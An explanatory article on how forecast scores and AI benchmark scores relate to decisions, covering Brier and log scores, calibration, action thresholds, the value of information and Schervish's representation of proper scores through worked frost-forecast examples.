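# When better forecasts and higher benchmark scores change decisions

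## What forecasts, scores and decision thresholds are

People judge forecasters by how close their probabilities came to what happened, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by how many test tasks they solve. Either score can improve without giving anyone a reason to act differently. People can often calculate beforehand whether an improvement will change a decision, using arithmetic that comes mostly from weather forecasting.

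In an invented example, a market gardener reads a frost forecast every evening and can cover her seedlings overnight. Covering them costs 2, and a frost on uncovered seedlings costs her 10. The season has 80 nights, with frost on 40 of them. At first the forecaster knows only this overall rate, so he says 50% every evening. With a better model, he says 25% on half the evenings and 75% on the other half. These probabilities match the frequencies, since frost comes on 10 of the 40 "25%" nights and 30 of the 40 "75%" nights. By the most common measure of forecast error, his error has fallen by a quarter. The gardener still covers her seedlings every night, and rightly, because even a 25% chance of losing 10 is worse than paying 2. The season costs her 160 with either set of forecasts.

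Real forecasts leave some of their users in the same position. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson calculated what a set of yes/no rain forecasts was worth to different users. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made the forecasts five days ahead for the winter of 2001–02. Users whose precaution cost about 30% of the loss it prevented got up to 40% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have brought. Users whose precaution cost less than 20% or more than 60% of the loss got no benefit, because they would have done at least as well by ignoring the forecast and either always or never taking the precaution.

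In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished the *quality* of forecasts, which is how closely they match what happened, from their *value*, which is the benefit decision-makers get from using them. He added *consistency*, the match between what a forecaster believes and what he announces. He also warned that when quality is treated as a single number, higher quality may not always bring higher value.

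### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For a yes/no event such as frost, one number is enough. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on that number and the outcome, and the forecaster's score is the average penalty over many occasions.

The best-known rule dates from 1950, when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried to solve a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters who knew how their superiors would mark them could do better by "playing the system" than by announcing what they thought. His remedy was to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster says 80% for rain. If it rains, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the penalty is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.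 The Brier score is the mean of these penalties, and lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his published figures are twice the modern ones.)

Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome encourages a forecaster to announce the probability he believes. If he believes the probability is q and announces p, his expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². He can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when he announces what he believes. Leaving the gap unsquared would encourage false certainty, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 30% but only 0.30 for announcing 0%.

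Statisticians call a rule *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the 80% forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it rains and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates its users with the Brier score, while Metaculus, a rival site, uses the log score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scores, including these two, as rewards for training language models to forecast.

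The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, while the log penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that over ten days Ann gives 95% to what happens on nine of them and 1% to what happens on the tenth, while Bob gives 65% to what happens every day. Lower is better on both scores, so Ann is ahead on the Brier score, 0.10 to 0.12, but Bob is ahead on the log score, 0.43 to 0.51. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they conclude that whoever compares forecasters has to pick the score with the application in mind. A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecaster with the better score is the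 more useful one.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as he says they will, so that rain follows 20% of his 20% forecasts. Brier's paper includes such a check on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When they put it at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain was more common when they gave it a higher chance, but their high forecasts overstated how often it would rain.

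Untrained people tend to make the same mistake to a greater degree. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), researchers asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that white blood cells in pictures were of a cancerous type. Almost half of the estimates were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, yet the novices put only about 70% of the cells on the right side of 50%.

Calibration alone is a low bar. The gardener's forecaster was perfectly calibrated when he said 50% every night, and his forecasts told her nothing about which nights to worry about. What he lacked was *sharpness*. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as the concentration of the forecast distributions. It is a property of the forecasts alone, whereas one can check calibration only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Their advice is to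 aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. For a yes/no event, a common measure of sharpness is the variance of the forecast probabilities, that is, how far they spread around their own average. (The word has other uses. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, follows an older convention and gives the name to the uncertainty that remains after one has seen the forecast.)

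For a calibrated forecaster, the Brier score depends on only two quantities:

Brier score = base rate × (1 − base rate) − variance of the forecasts

The base rate is the overall frequency of the event. Because the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens on a share p of the days on which the forecast is p. The average penalty on those days is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which equals p(1 − p), or p − p². Calibration also means that the average of p over all days is the base rate. The average of p² over all days is the square of the base rate plus the variance of the forecasts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the identity.

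In the frost case the base rate is 0.5, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasts of 25% and 75% each lie 0.25 from the average, so their variance is 0.0625. Subtracting this from 0.25 gives the new score of 0.1875, which is a quarter lower. If a forecaster is not calibrated, the calculation uses the variance of the actual frequencies that follow each forecast instead of the variance of the forecasts. It then adds a penalty for miscalibration, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency that follows it.

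The identity has no term for the seedlings or the cost of covering them. Spread in the forecasts counts the same whether or not it moves any forecast past the threshold at which a reader would act differently.

### From a probability to an action

That point is the *action threshold*, the probability at which the decision-maker is indifferent between two actions. In the gardener's case, covering the seedlings costs 2 whatever happens. Leaving them uncovered costs 10 with probability p, or 10p on average. She should cover them when 10p is greater than 2, so when p is above 20%. In this simple case the threshold equals the *cost-loss ratio*, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. The forecaster's three numbers (25%, 50% and 75%) are all above 20%, so his improvement did not change her decisions.

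Most choices are less tidy, because precautions often work only in part and needless action can do harm of its own. The general version needs four payoffs, with higher numbers better:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A₁ | A₀ |
| Do not act | N₁ | N₀ |

Setting the expected payoffs of the two rows equal and solving for the probability gives

threshold = (N₀ − A₀) / [(N₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − N₁)]

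Here N₀ − A₀ is the loss from acting when there was no need, and A₁ − N₁ is the gain from acting when there was. The formula applies when both are positive. If either is negative, one action is at least as good whatever happens, and no forecast of the event can improve the choice. The gardener's payoffs are −2 and −2 for covering and −10 and 0 for not covering, so the threshold is again 2/(2 + 8) = 20%.

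If her covers are thin and a frost still does damage worth 4 to covered seedlings, A₁ becomes −6 and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. She should then leave the seedlings bare on every night with a 25% forecast, and the same improvement in the forecasts is now useful to her.

In practice, thresholds are often low. Richardson collects estimates of cost-loss ratios from earlier studies: 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft. He also shows that payoffs can be measured on any consistent scale of preference, not only in money. Someone who especially dreads the large loss will act at a lower probability than the financial ratio suggests.

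Calibration matters because the reader compares the forecaster's number directly with a threshold. Someone who read Brier's 85 forecasts and acted at 60% or above would have acted whenever the forecasters said 80% or more, although it rained on only half of those occasions. A reader with enough past forecasts and outcomes can generally correct such errors, in this case by reading "80% or more" as 50%. This correction can't distinguish between nights to which the forecaster gave the same probability.

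Equally sharp forecasts can also differ in how useful they are for a decision. Suppose a second frost forecaster says 0% on 10 nights, 100% on 10 nights and 50% on the remaining 60, and frost occurs at exactly those rates. The variance of his forecasts is 0.0625 and his Brier score is 0.1875, both equal to his colleague's. But the gardener with the good covers can leave her seedlings bare on the ten 0% nights, which saves her 20 over the season. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* makes the general point that sets of judgments that separate events from non-events equally well, by the usual summary measure, can support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

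### Benchmarks, and the difference between better information and better work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that people use to compare AI systems. It might consist of 500 programming problems, each with tests that a solution must pass, and the score is usually the percentage solved. Unlike a forecast score, which measures how well stated probabilities match events, this kind of score measures how many answers are correct, regardless of how confident the system was.

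The blood-cell experiment happens to separate the two. The researchers showed participants the output of a single image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for so accurate a system. Another saw a recalibrated version, and a third saw only its verdicts. A count of right answers would not distinguish the three displays. A Brier score would distinguish the first from the second, and so would a doctor who orders a further test at a 5% chance of cancer. (Some benchmarks consist of forecasting questions and use the Brier score, and for those the contrast disappears.)

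A more important difference is where the benefit comes from. A forecast has value only if it changes someone's choices. Decision theorists call the expected gain from those changes the value of information, and it was zero for the gardener with the good covers when the forecast improved from "always 50%" to "25% or 75%". A more capable system can do better work even if the decision to use it stays the same. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 invoices a month through an AI system and moves to a version that makes 20 errors instead of 40. If each error costs 15 to fix, the firm saves 300 a month. Somebody had to approve the new version, but after that the firm saves the money without anyone reading a score or changing a procedure. Asking whether anyone would decide differently is the right test for the frost forecast, but using it for the invoices would mean missing a real gain.

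A benchmark score has a third role, as evidence about the system. A higher score does not itself improve the system's work on invoices, but it can inform choices about the system, such as whether to buy it, how many of its invoices a clerk should check, or whether its developer should release it. A new score that could not change any of these choices is worth as little as the gardener's improved forecast, even if the system itself is valuable. When an AI system makes forecasts, its output is also information, so a better system helps only if the people or programs that use its forecasts choose differently as a result.

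There are four questions to ask about a gain in information from a forecaster or a benchmark, and asking them in this order saves effort.

1. Can the choice change? If the same action is best for every forecast or score that could plausibly arrive, the inquiry is over. The gardener with the good covers stops here.
2. Does the gain lie where the choice changes? Forecasts that become sharper between 60% and 90% do nothing for someone whose threshold is 20%.
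3. Does the score measure what matters? Test tasks may differ from the job, or the score may count cheap and expensive errors alike. A benchmark may also have reached saturation, the state in which leading systems all score so high that it no longer separates them.
4. Will anyone act? Someone has to see the number, believe it, and have the authority and the time to do something else.

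## Working out whether better information can change the choice, and what it is worth

Before paying for a better forecast, a user can calculate whether it could change her decision and how much she would gain. She needs to know the payoffs of her options, her current probability, which forecasts she might receive, and how often she would receive each one.

Suppose the gardener moves to a milder district, where frost comes on 10% of nights. Her costs are unchanged, so her threshold is still 20%. A local service offers her a calibrated forecast, signal C, which gives a 30% chance of frost on one night in ten and a 7.8% chance on the other nine. She can work out the forecast's value in five steps.

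1. List the actions and what each one costs under each outcome. Covering costs 2 with or without a frost. Not covering costs 10 if there is a frost and nothing otherwise.
2. Find the best action on current information. At 10%, leaving the seedlings bare costs 1 a night on average and covering them costs 2, so she leaves them bare.
3. List the forecasts that might come and how often. Their weighted average has to equal her current probability, and here it does: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 7.8% is 10%, apart from rounding. If the two differ, she has made a mistake in the list or her current probability is off.
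4. Find the best action after each forecast. At 30% she should cover, because 2 is less than 3. At 7.8% she should leave the seedlings bare, at an average cost of 0.78.
5. Average the costs and compare. One night in ten costs 2 and the rest cost 0.78, which makes 0.9 a night. Without the forecast she pays 1, so signal C is worth 0.1 a night.

As a formula, the value of information is

V = E[max over a of E(u(a) | signal)] − max over a of E(u(a))

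where u(a) is the payoff of action a, higher being better, and E is an average over what might happen. In the first term she chooses after seeing the signal, and in the second she chooses without it. The gardener's two terms are −0.9 and −1.

If the signal reveals the outcome with certainty, V is the *expected value of perfect information*. The gardener would then cover only on frosty nights, at an average cost of 0.2, so perfect information is worth 0.8 a night. No frost forecast can be worth more than that to her, so she can turn down a service that charges 0.9, however accurate it is.

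A rival service offers signal B, which is also calibrated and gives 2% or 18%, equally often. It has the better Brier score (0.0836 against 0.0856) and the better log score (0.285 against 0.307), because both scores reward movement anywhere on the scale. But 18% is below her threshold, so she would leave the seedlings bare every night and lose 1 on average, as she does now. Signal B is therefore worth nothing to her. Sharpening it to 0% or 20% would not change that, since she is indifferent at exactly 20%.

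Many signals are not probabilities, so the user has to convert them first. Analysts call the value of imperfect evidence, such as a test, a survey or a trial, the *expected value of sample information*. Suppose a sensor beeps before 60% of frosts and also on 10% of frost-free evenings. In 1,000 nights it beeps before 60 of the 100 frosts and on 90 of the 900 other nights, so frost follows 40% of the beeps and the gardener should cover when she hears one. Covering saves her 8 when frost follows and costs her 2 when it doesn't. Over 1,000 nights she saves 60 × 8 − 90 × 2 = 300, or 0.3 a night.

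A cheaper sensor beeps on 30% of frost-free evenings. Frost is still three times as likely after a beep as after silence. But it follows only 18% of beeps, so she should ignore them, which makes the sensor worth nothing on its own.

The same information can be worth very different amounts to people who start from different beliefs. Kuwayama and Aldy (2022), in *Value of Science 203*, retell an example by the economist James Quirk. A farmer can harvest a $50,000 crop today for $10,000, or over two days for $2,500 a day and risk losing half of it to heavy rain tomorrow. If she puts the chance of rain at 22%, she is indifferent between the two plans, and a perfect forecast is worth about $3,890 to her. The forecast is worth less the further her estimate is from 22%, falling to $875 at 5% and to zero at 0% or 100%.

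Kuwayama and Aldy point out that a farmer who feels certain will calculate that a forecast is worth nothing to her, even if she is wrong. Suppose she feels sure of a dry day when the real chance of rain is 30%. If she had a forecast and believed it, she would gain $5,250 on average, more than a farmer with accurate beliefs could ever gain from one. Overconfident users are therefore poor judges of how much a forecast would help them.

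### Why free information cannot have negative value for one person choosing alone

Better information can still lead to a worse result on a particular night. When signal C puts the chance of frost at 30% and the gardener covers her seedlings, seven times out of ten there is no frost and she has wasted 2. But looking at the signal cannot make her worse off on average.

Before she looks, she could resolve to do whatever she would have done anyway, regardless of the signal. That plan has exactly the payoff of choosing now. Choosing the best action after each signal does at least as well in every case, so it does at least as well on average. In symbols, let g(a, k) be the probability of signal k multiplied by the expected payoff of action a after that signal. Then

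Σₖ maxₐ g(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ g(a, k)

and V is the difference between the two sides.

The information has zero value exactly when one action is best, or tied for best, after every possible signal. You can test this without averaging by checking whether any possible signal would make another action strictly better than the one you would choose now. If none would, the value is zero.

The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts that he was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given the name of its jockey, and another given the jockey and everything else we know. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both probabilities are correct, and the puzzle is why we should bet on the second. Good answered that we expect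 to do better by using it.

*Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note written in the 1920s but published long after Ramsey's death, contains an earlier version of the proof. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson also published two related arguments in 1931. One assumes that a bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and concludes that more evidence never lowers the bettor's actual winnings over a run of bets. The other drops this assumption and concludes only that more evidence never lowers the bettor's *expected* winnings.

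Anyone buying forecasts should distinguish between Hosiasson's two conclusions. V is the user's expected gain, but she can count on getting it over many occasions only if the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose the gardener trusts signal C's stated probabilities, but frost follows only 10% of its "30%" forecasts. On nights with those forecasts, she pays 2 to avoid an average loss of 1. Averaged over all nights, she is 0.1 a night worse off than with no forecast.

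Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out further assumptions of Good's proof. Finding out must not change the thing in question. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello tests whether a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The chooser must also expect to revise her beliefs properly and then pick the best action. She need not expect to learn anything for certain. Skyrms shows that the argument works for any change of belief that she now regards as legitimate learning, which implies that her current probability equals the average of the ones she might end up with. The argument therefore also covers a forecast that only moves her probability from 10% to 30%.

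The theorem also depends on the account of rational choice, and it fails under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the news would be that you had chosen it. In Skyrms's example, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. She now lets you look inside before you choose. If you look, you will take both the box and the $1,000 whatever you see, which is evidence that she predicted this and left the box empty. Under evidential decision theory, you should therefore refuse the free look.

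Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can only put the chance of frost somewhere between 5% and 30%. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". These objections don't matter much to a gardener who has a definite probability and a forecast that does not affect the weather. She is most likely to break the condition that the information be free, but she can subtract its price and the value of the time she spends on it from V.

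### All-or-nothing, graded and rationed choices

Signal B is worthless to the gardener because she has only two options and one threshold. Other users would prefer signal B to signal C. The table shows what each signal adds, compared with knowing only the 10% base rate.

| Choice | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|
| Cover or not (cost 2, loss 10): saving per night | 0 | 0.1 |
| Heater with any setting, squared-error loss: saving per night | 0.0064 | 0.0044 |
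| Repeated betting at fixed odds: growth per bet | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 10 covers for 100 plots: extra frosts caught | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 covers for 100 plots: extra frosts caught | 4.0 | 1.1 |

In an all-or-nothing choice, a better forecast helps only by crossing the threshold. For someone like the gardener, who would not act on current information, the forecast's value is the average amount by which it exceeds the threshold over all nights, counting forecasts below the threshold as zero, multiplied by the loss. Signal C exceeds the 20% threshold by ten percentage points on one night in ten, so its value is 0.1 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.1. (For someone who would act on current information, the calculation uses the shortfalls below the threshold instead.) A forecast is therefore worth more the further it lands beyond the threshold, but splitting the "30%" nights into some at 25% and some at 35% adds no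 value, because she covers on all of them anyway.

#### Graded choices

Many choices are a matter of degree, such as how much stock to order or how high to set a heater. In Ramsey's note, the chooser sets continuous variables like these, and the best setting changes whenever the probability of the event changes. Skyrms explains that any evidence that bears on the event then has positive value, even if it is weak.

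Suppose the gardener has a heater that she can set anywhere from 0 to 1. A frosty night needs 1, any other night needs 0, and her loss is the squared error, meaning the square of the difference between her setting and the one the night needs. Her best setting is then the probability of frost, so with a calibrated forecast her average loss is the forecast's Brier score. Any improvement in that score reduces her average loss by the same amount, so she prefers signal B.

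Small errors cause her very little extra loss, though, because that loss is the square of the error. An error of one percentage point adds 0.0001, while an error of ten points adds a hundred times as much. Cutting a typical error from 8 points to 4 removes three-quarters of the extra loss, and cutting it from 4 to 2 removes only a further three-sixteenths of the original amount. Roughly the same holds for most graded choices, because the payoff curve is nearly flat around its peak. So improving an already good forecast helps her only a little here, though every improvement is worth something.

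Kelly betting is a graded choice in which a better log score means faster growth of the bettor's money. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that someone who bets repeatedly should maximise the average growth rate of her money, which means maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth. Suppose a bookmaker who knows only the 10% base rate pays 10 for every 1 staked on frost and 1.11 for every 1 staked on no frost. A Kelly bettor divides all her money between the two in proportion to her probabilities. If she too knows only the base rate, she breaks even whatever happens. If she has a calibrated forecast, her growth rate equals the forecast's improvement in log score over the base rate. After 100 bets, her money would typically multiply by about 57 with signal B and by about 6 with signal C.

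Small errors also lose her little money, except when the probability is near 0% or 100%. If she rounds B's 2% down to zero and stakes nothing on frost, the first frost on such a night ruins her.

#### Choices under limited capacity

Other users can't act on every case that deserves it. A nursery, for example, might have 100 scattered plots but only 10 covers, already paid for and free to use. It would cover the 10 plots with the highest chance of frost, so the forecast matters only for choosing those 10.

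With no forecast, 10 covers catch one frost a night on average. Signal B gives 50 plots an 18% chance of frost, so covering any 10 of them catches 1.8. Signal C gives 10 plots a 30% chance, so covering those catches 3. With 50 covers, B catches 9 frosts and C catches 6.1, because C gives the other 90 plots the same 7.8% chance. The better signal therefore depends on how many covers the nursery has, with B overtaking C at about 22.

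When the number of covers is fixed, a better forecast is worth nothing unless it changes which plots get covered. The forecaster could double every probability, or sort the bottom 50 plots perfectly, and the nursery would still put its 10 covers in the same places. If a better forecast moves a cover from one plot to another, the gain is the difference between the two plots' probabilities multiplied by the loss that a cover prevents. If some plots hold more valuable plants, the nursery should rank plots by expected loss prevented instead of by probability. The actual probabilities matter again when the nursery considers buying an eleventh cover, because it then has to compare the eleventh plot's expected loss with the cover's price.

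### When a little information is worth nothing

Trying a small amount of a new source of information can mislead a user about whether a larger amount is worth having. The cheap sensor beeps before 60% of frosts and on 30% of other evenings, and one sensor alone is worth nothing. If she rents two whose errors are independent and covers only when both beep, frost follows 31% of the double beeps, and the pair is worth 0.126 a night. With the best rule for each number of sensors, three are worth 0.130 and four are worth 0.230. If each sensor costs 0.04 a night to rent, she loses money on one, makes a profit on two, and makes a larger profit on four.

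Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the *marginal* value of information is zero when one has none. This means that the gain from a tiny amount is negligible even relative to that amount. If the information is ever useful, its value must then rise more than proportionally over some range, which economists call a nonconcavity. People therefore won't buy small quantities of such information at a constant price per unit. As the price falls, they go from buying none to buying a lot.

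With all-or-nothing choices, a very weak signal changes nothing unless a person's beliefs are already near the threshold for switching. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, notes that each of finitely many serious options is best over a whole region of beliefs, so a signal that hardly moves someone from the interior of a region leaves her choice unchanged. For many graded choices, the value of a signal also starts with a slope of zero, because the payoff is nearly flat around the best setting. If a weak signal moves the gardener's probability from 10% to either 9% or 11%, adjusting the heater saves her 0.0001. The saving grows with the square of the movement, so a signal that moves her probability twice as far saves four times as much.

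*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001 working paper; journal version 2002) spells out the conditions. The original theorem assumes finitely many states of the world and finitely many signals. As the amount of information rises from zero, the probability of each signal in each state must change smoothly, and the best action must change continuously, starting from a single action that the chooser takes whatever the signal. At first, shifting probability between signals has no effect because she takes the same action after all of them. Adjusting her action does bring a gain, but near the best action that gain is negligible in proportion to the amount of information.

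These conditions can fail in ordinary situations. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, the chooser starts out exactly indifferent, so even the slightest evidence decides the choice. The gardener would be in this position if frost came on 20% of nights. She would then gain 0.05 a night from a signal that moved her estimate to 19% or 21%, and 0.10 from one that moved it to 18% or 22%. In another example, a signal comes rarely but is conclusive. Even a sensor that works on only 1% of nights, but is always right on those nights, is worth 1% of 0.8, or 0.008 a night, to the gardener.

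The result also depends on how the information is produced. When Chade and Schlee measure the amount of information by the number of independent readings of a quantity, each with normally distributed error, the smoothness condition fails and the value of the first readings can be proportional to their number. This model seems reasonable to them for a consumer learning about a product's quality. It seems less suitable for a firm learning about demand by changing its price, because the first small change may reveal almost nothing.

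They find that the marginal value of information starts at zero only under severe restrictions on the kinds of information available, but they also find it hard to guarantee diminishing returns throughout. In one of their examples, which needs unlimited payoffs, the value of normally distributed readings always rises more than in proportion to their number. They cite work by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith showing that, with finitely many states and actions, the marginal value of further observations eventually falls. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, later found a condition on the information alone that makes its initial marginal value zero for decision-makers with any preferences.

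Whitmeyer shows that the value of a given amount of information depends on who designs it. He measures the amount by how far the information moves beliefs on average, and his family of measures includes the improvement in a calibrated forecast's Brier or log score. If someone picks the most useful signal of each size for a particular decision, even the first small amount has positive marginal value, and returns never increase. When the least useful signal of each size is picked instead, and there are finitely many states and options, small amounts are worth nothing except to a person who starts out indifferent.

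For the gardener, a forecast of 30% on one night in a thousand, and very nearly 10% otherwise, improves the Brier score by only 0.00004 but is worth 0.001 a night. Signal B improves the score 160 times as much but is worth nothing. So if a user can tell the forecaster which decision she faces, even a small improvement in the score may be valuable. If she can only get a general improvement, a disappointing trial of a small one is weak evidence about the value of a larger one.

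### Late forecasts and plans that are expensive to change

The formula for V assumes that the signal arrives while every action is still available at its original price. If the gardener has to decide at noon and the forecast comes at six, it is worth nothing to her, however accurate it is.

More often she can still act late but has to pay more. Suppose covering costs 2 in the afternoon and 4 after dark. With a perfect forecast in the evening, she pays 4 on one night in ten, or 0.4 a night on average, so the forecast is worth 0.6 a night instead of 0.8. Signal C is worth nothing if it arrives in the evening, because the higher cost raises her threshold for covering to 40%.

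A good late forecast can make an earlier one worthless. Suppose signal C arrives in the afternoon and a perfect forecast follows in the evening. Even when C puts the chance of frost at 30%, the gardener should wait, because covering at once costs 2, while waiting has a 30% chance of costing 4, or 1.2 on average. She would cover in the afternoon only if the chance of frost were above 50%, so signal C, worth 0.1 by itself, adds nothing when she expects the evening forecast.

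Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing Predictability*, study this trade-off in a model where forecasts are repeatedly updated. In their leading example, a relief organisation plans on Sunday for a hurricane that should reach land on Friday, knowing that a more accurate forecast of its path will arrive each day and that changing the plans will cost money. The decision-maker in the model tries to stay adapted to changing conditions, and large adjustments cost disproportionately more than small ones. In every period she receives forecasts for all future periods, and the accuracy of each forecast depends only on how far ahead it is made. Millner and Heyen calculate how much accuracy at each distance into the future is worth to her.

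When a decision-maker can easily adjust her plans or cares little about the future, a little extra accuracy is worth most for the next period and less for each later one. If adjusting is hard and she is patient, the value rises at first and then declines, but it often peaks only a step or two ahead. Even people who find it hard to change course therefore tend to gain more from good short-range forecasts than one might expect, because they can correct their plans in stages.

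Millner and Heyen apply the model to 45 years of progress in forecasting the paths of Atlantic hurricanes. Errors fell most in the longest-range forecasts, but for many decision-makers most of the increase in value came from the smaller improvements at short and medium range. This finding depends on the model's assumptions that conditions in different periods are independent and that decision-makers can revise any plan at a cost. It would be a poor guide to a choice that nobody can reverse, such as where to build a dam, because forecasts made after construction can't improve the decision.

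### When other people respond

Good's theorem applies to one person whose options stay the same when she learns something. If other people learn it too and change what they offer her, free information can leave everyone worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971, and insurance is the standard example.

Suppose 100 growers in different valleys each have wealth of 20 and a 10% chance of losing 10 of it to frost, and none of them has any covers. If they agree to share their losses, each pays 1 into a fund that compensates those who are hit, and each ends up with 19 for certain (ignoring chance variation in the number of frosts). Now suppose a perfect forecast for every valley becomes public before they sign. The growers who are safe will not pay in, so the fund can't compensate the rest. Before the forecast comes out, each grower therefore faces a 90% chance of having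 20 and a 10% chance of having 10. Her average wealth is still 19, but she is no longer insured. If she values wealth by its logarithm, a common way to model dislike of risk, this gamble is worth only as much to her as having 18.66 for certain.

The forecast has therefore left each of them worse off by the equivalent of 0.34, although it was free and never wrong. A single grower who received it in secret would have gained, because she could have joined the fund only when frost was coming to her valley. The forecast does harm because everyone learns it at once and withdraws the offer of insurance. It would do no harm if it came out after they had signed.

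Public forecasts can still benefit growers who can protect their crops. If each grower has a cover that costs 2 to use, the public forecast leaves her with 20 in a safe year and 18 in a frosty one. She values that as much as a certain 19.79, which is more than the insurance gave her. Whether public information helps or hurts the growers depends on how much of the loss it lets them prevent, compared with how much of the risk they could have shared without it.

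## Finding where on the probability scale a gain in score lies

A forecaster's Brier or log score is the sum of the losses that hypothetical users would suffer by acting on the forecasts, with one user for every possible action threshold. Splitting the sum by threshold shows which users gain from a better score.

### A proper score as a sum over users

The statistician Mark Schervish proved this in 1989 for proper scores of yes/no events. *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) builds up the result from a single decision about an umbrella. The same steps work for the gardener, who pays 2 to cover her seedlings and loses 10 if frost hits them uncovered.

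We first leave out the losses she can't avoid. If there is a frost, she loses at least 2, the cost of covering the seedlings, so leaving them bare loses her an extra 8. If there is no frost, covering them wastes 2. We then divide both figures by their sum, 10, which makes the loss 0.8 for a missed frost and 0.2 for a needless cover. These are 1 − t and t, where t is her threshold of 20%, and the same division gives 1 − t and t for anyone choosing between two actions. The sum measures how much she has at stake but doesn't affect what she should do, so Levinstein sets it aside at first.

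Her loss from a forecast p now depends only on the outcome and on which side of t the forecast falls. Call it the threshold loss, Lₜ:

- 1 − t if the event happens and p is below t
- t if the event does not happen and p is at or above t
- 0 otherwise

This is already a proper score, because she expects to do best by acting on the probability she believes. But it isn't strictly proper, since forecasts of 30% and 90% lead her to do the same thing and so get the same penalty.

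The last step is to add up the threshold losses of everyone who might use the forecast. Let w(t) be the weight on threshold t, which is larger if users are more likely to have that threshold or have more at stake when they do. The forecast's penalty is

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ w(t) Lₜ(p, y) dt

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If it happens, the losers are the users with thresholds above p, who did not act, so the penalty is the integral of w(t)(1 − t) from p to 1. If it does not happen, the losers are the users with thresholds up to p, who acted needlessly, and the penalty is the integral of w(t)t from 0 to p.

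Schervish's theorem is that every such sum is a proper score, and is strictly proper if every stretch of the scale has positive weight. Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes/no event is such a sum for some choice of weights.

The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold. If the event happens, the integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1 is (1 − p)², and if it does not, the integral of 2t from 0 to p is p². Both are the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The log score has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) at threshold t. If the event happens, the factor 1 − t cancels, and the integral of 1/t from p to 1 is −ln p.

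The log score's weight is about 25 times as large at a threshold of 1% as at 50%, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0% or 100%. Levinstein gives fire insurance as an example of a decision that calls for such weights, since someone who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at 1% will pay far more for a policy than someone who puts it at 0.01%. Even for insurance, the log score puts too much weight near the extremes, because Levinstein would act the same at one in a million as at one in ten million. For carrying an umbrella, he thinks most of the weight should be near the middle of the scale.

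### How a better score can leave a user no better off

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain where he would once have said 40%, and the day turns out dry. His Brier penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.16. The whole improvement comes from users with thresholds between 30% and 40%, who now skip a needless precaution, because everyone else acts as before. If it had rained, only those users would have been worse off for the change.

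One can score a model without seeing its probabilities, because only the side of the threshold on which each probability falls matters. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a method that checks only whether the hidden probability is at or above a given threshold. Repeating the check at different thresholds and suitably weighting the resulting losses gives an unbiased estimate of the full score.

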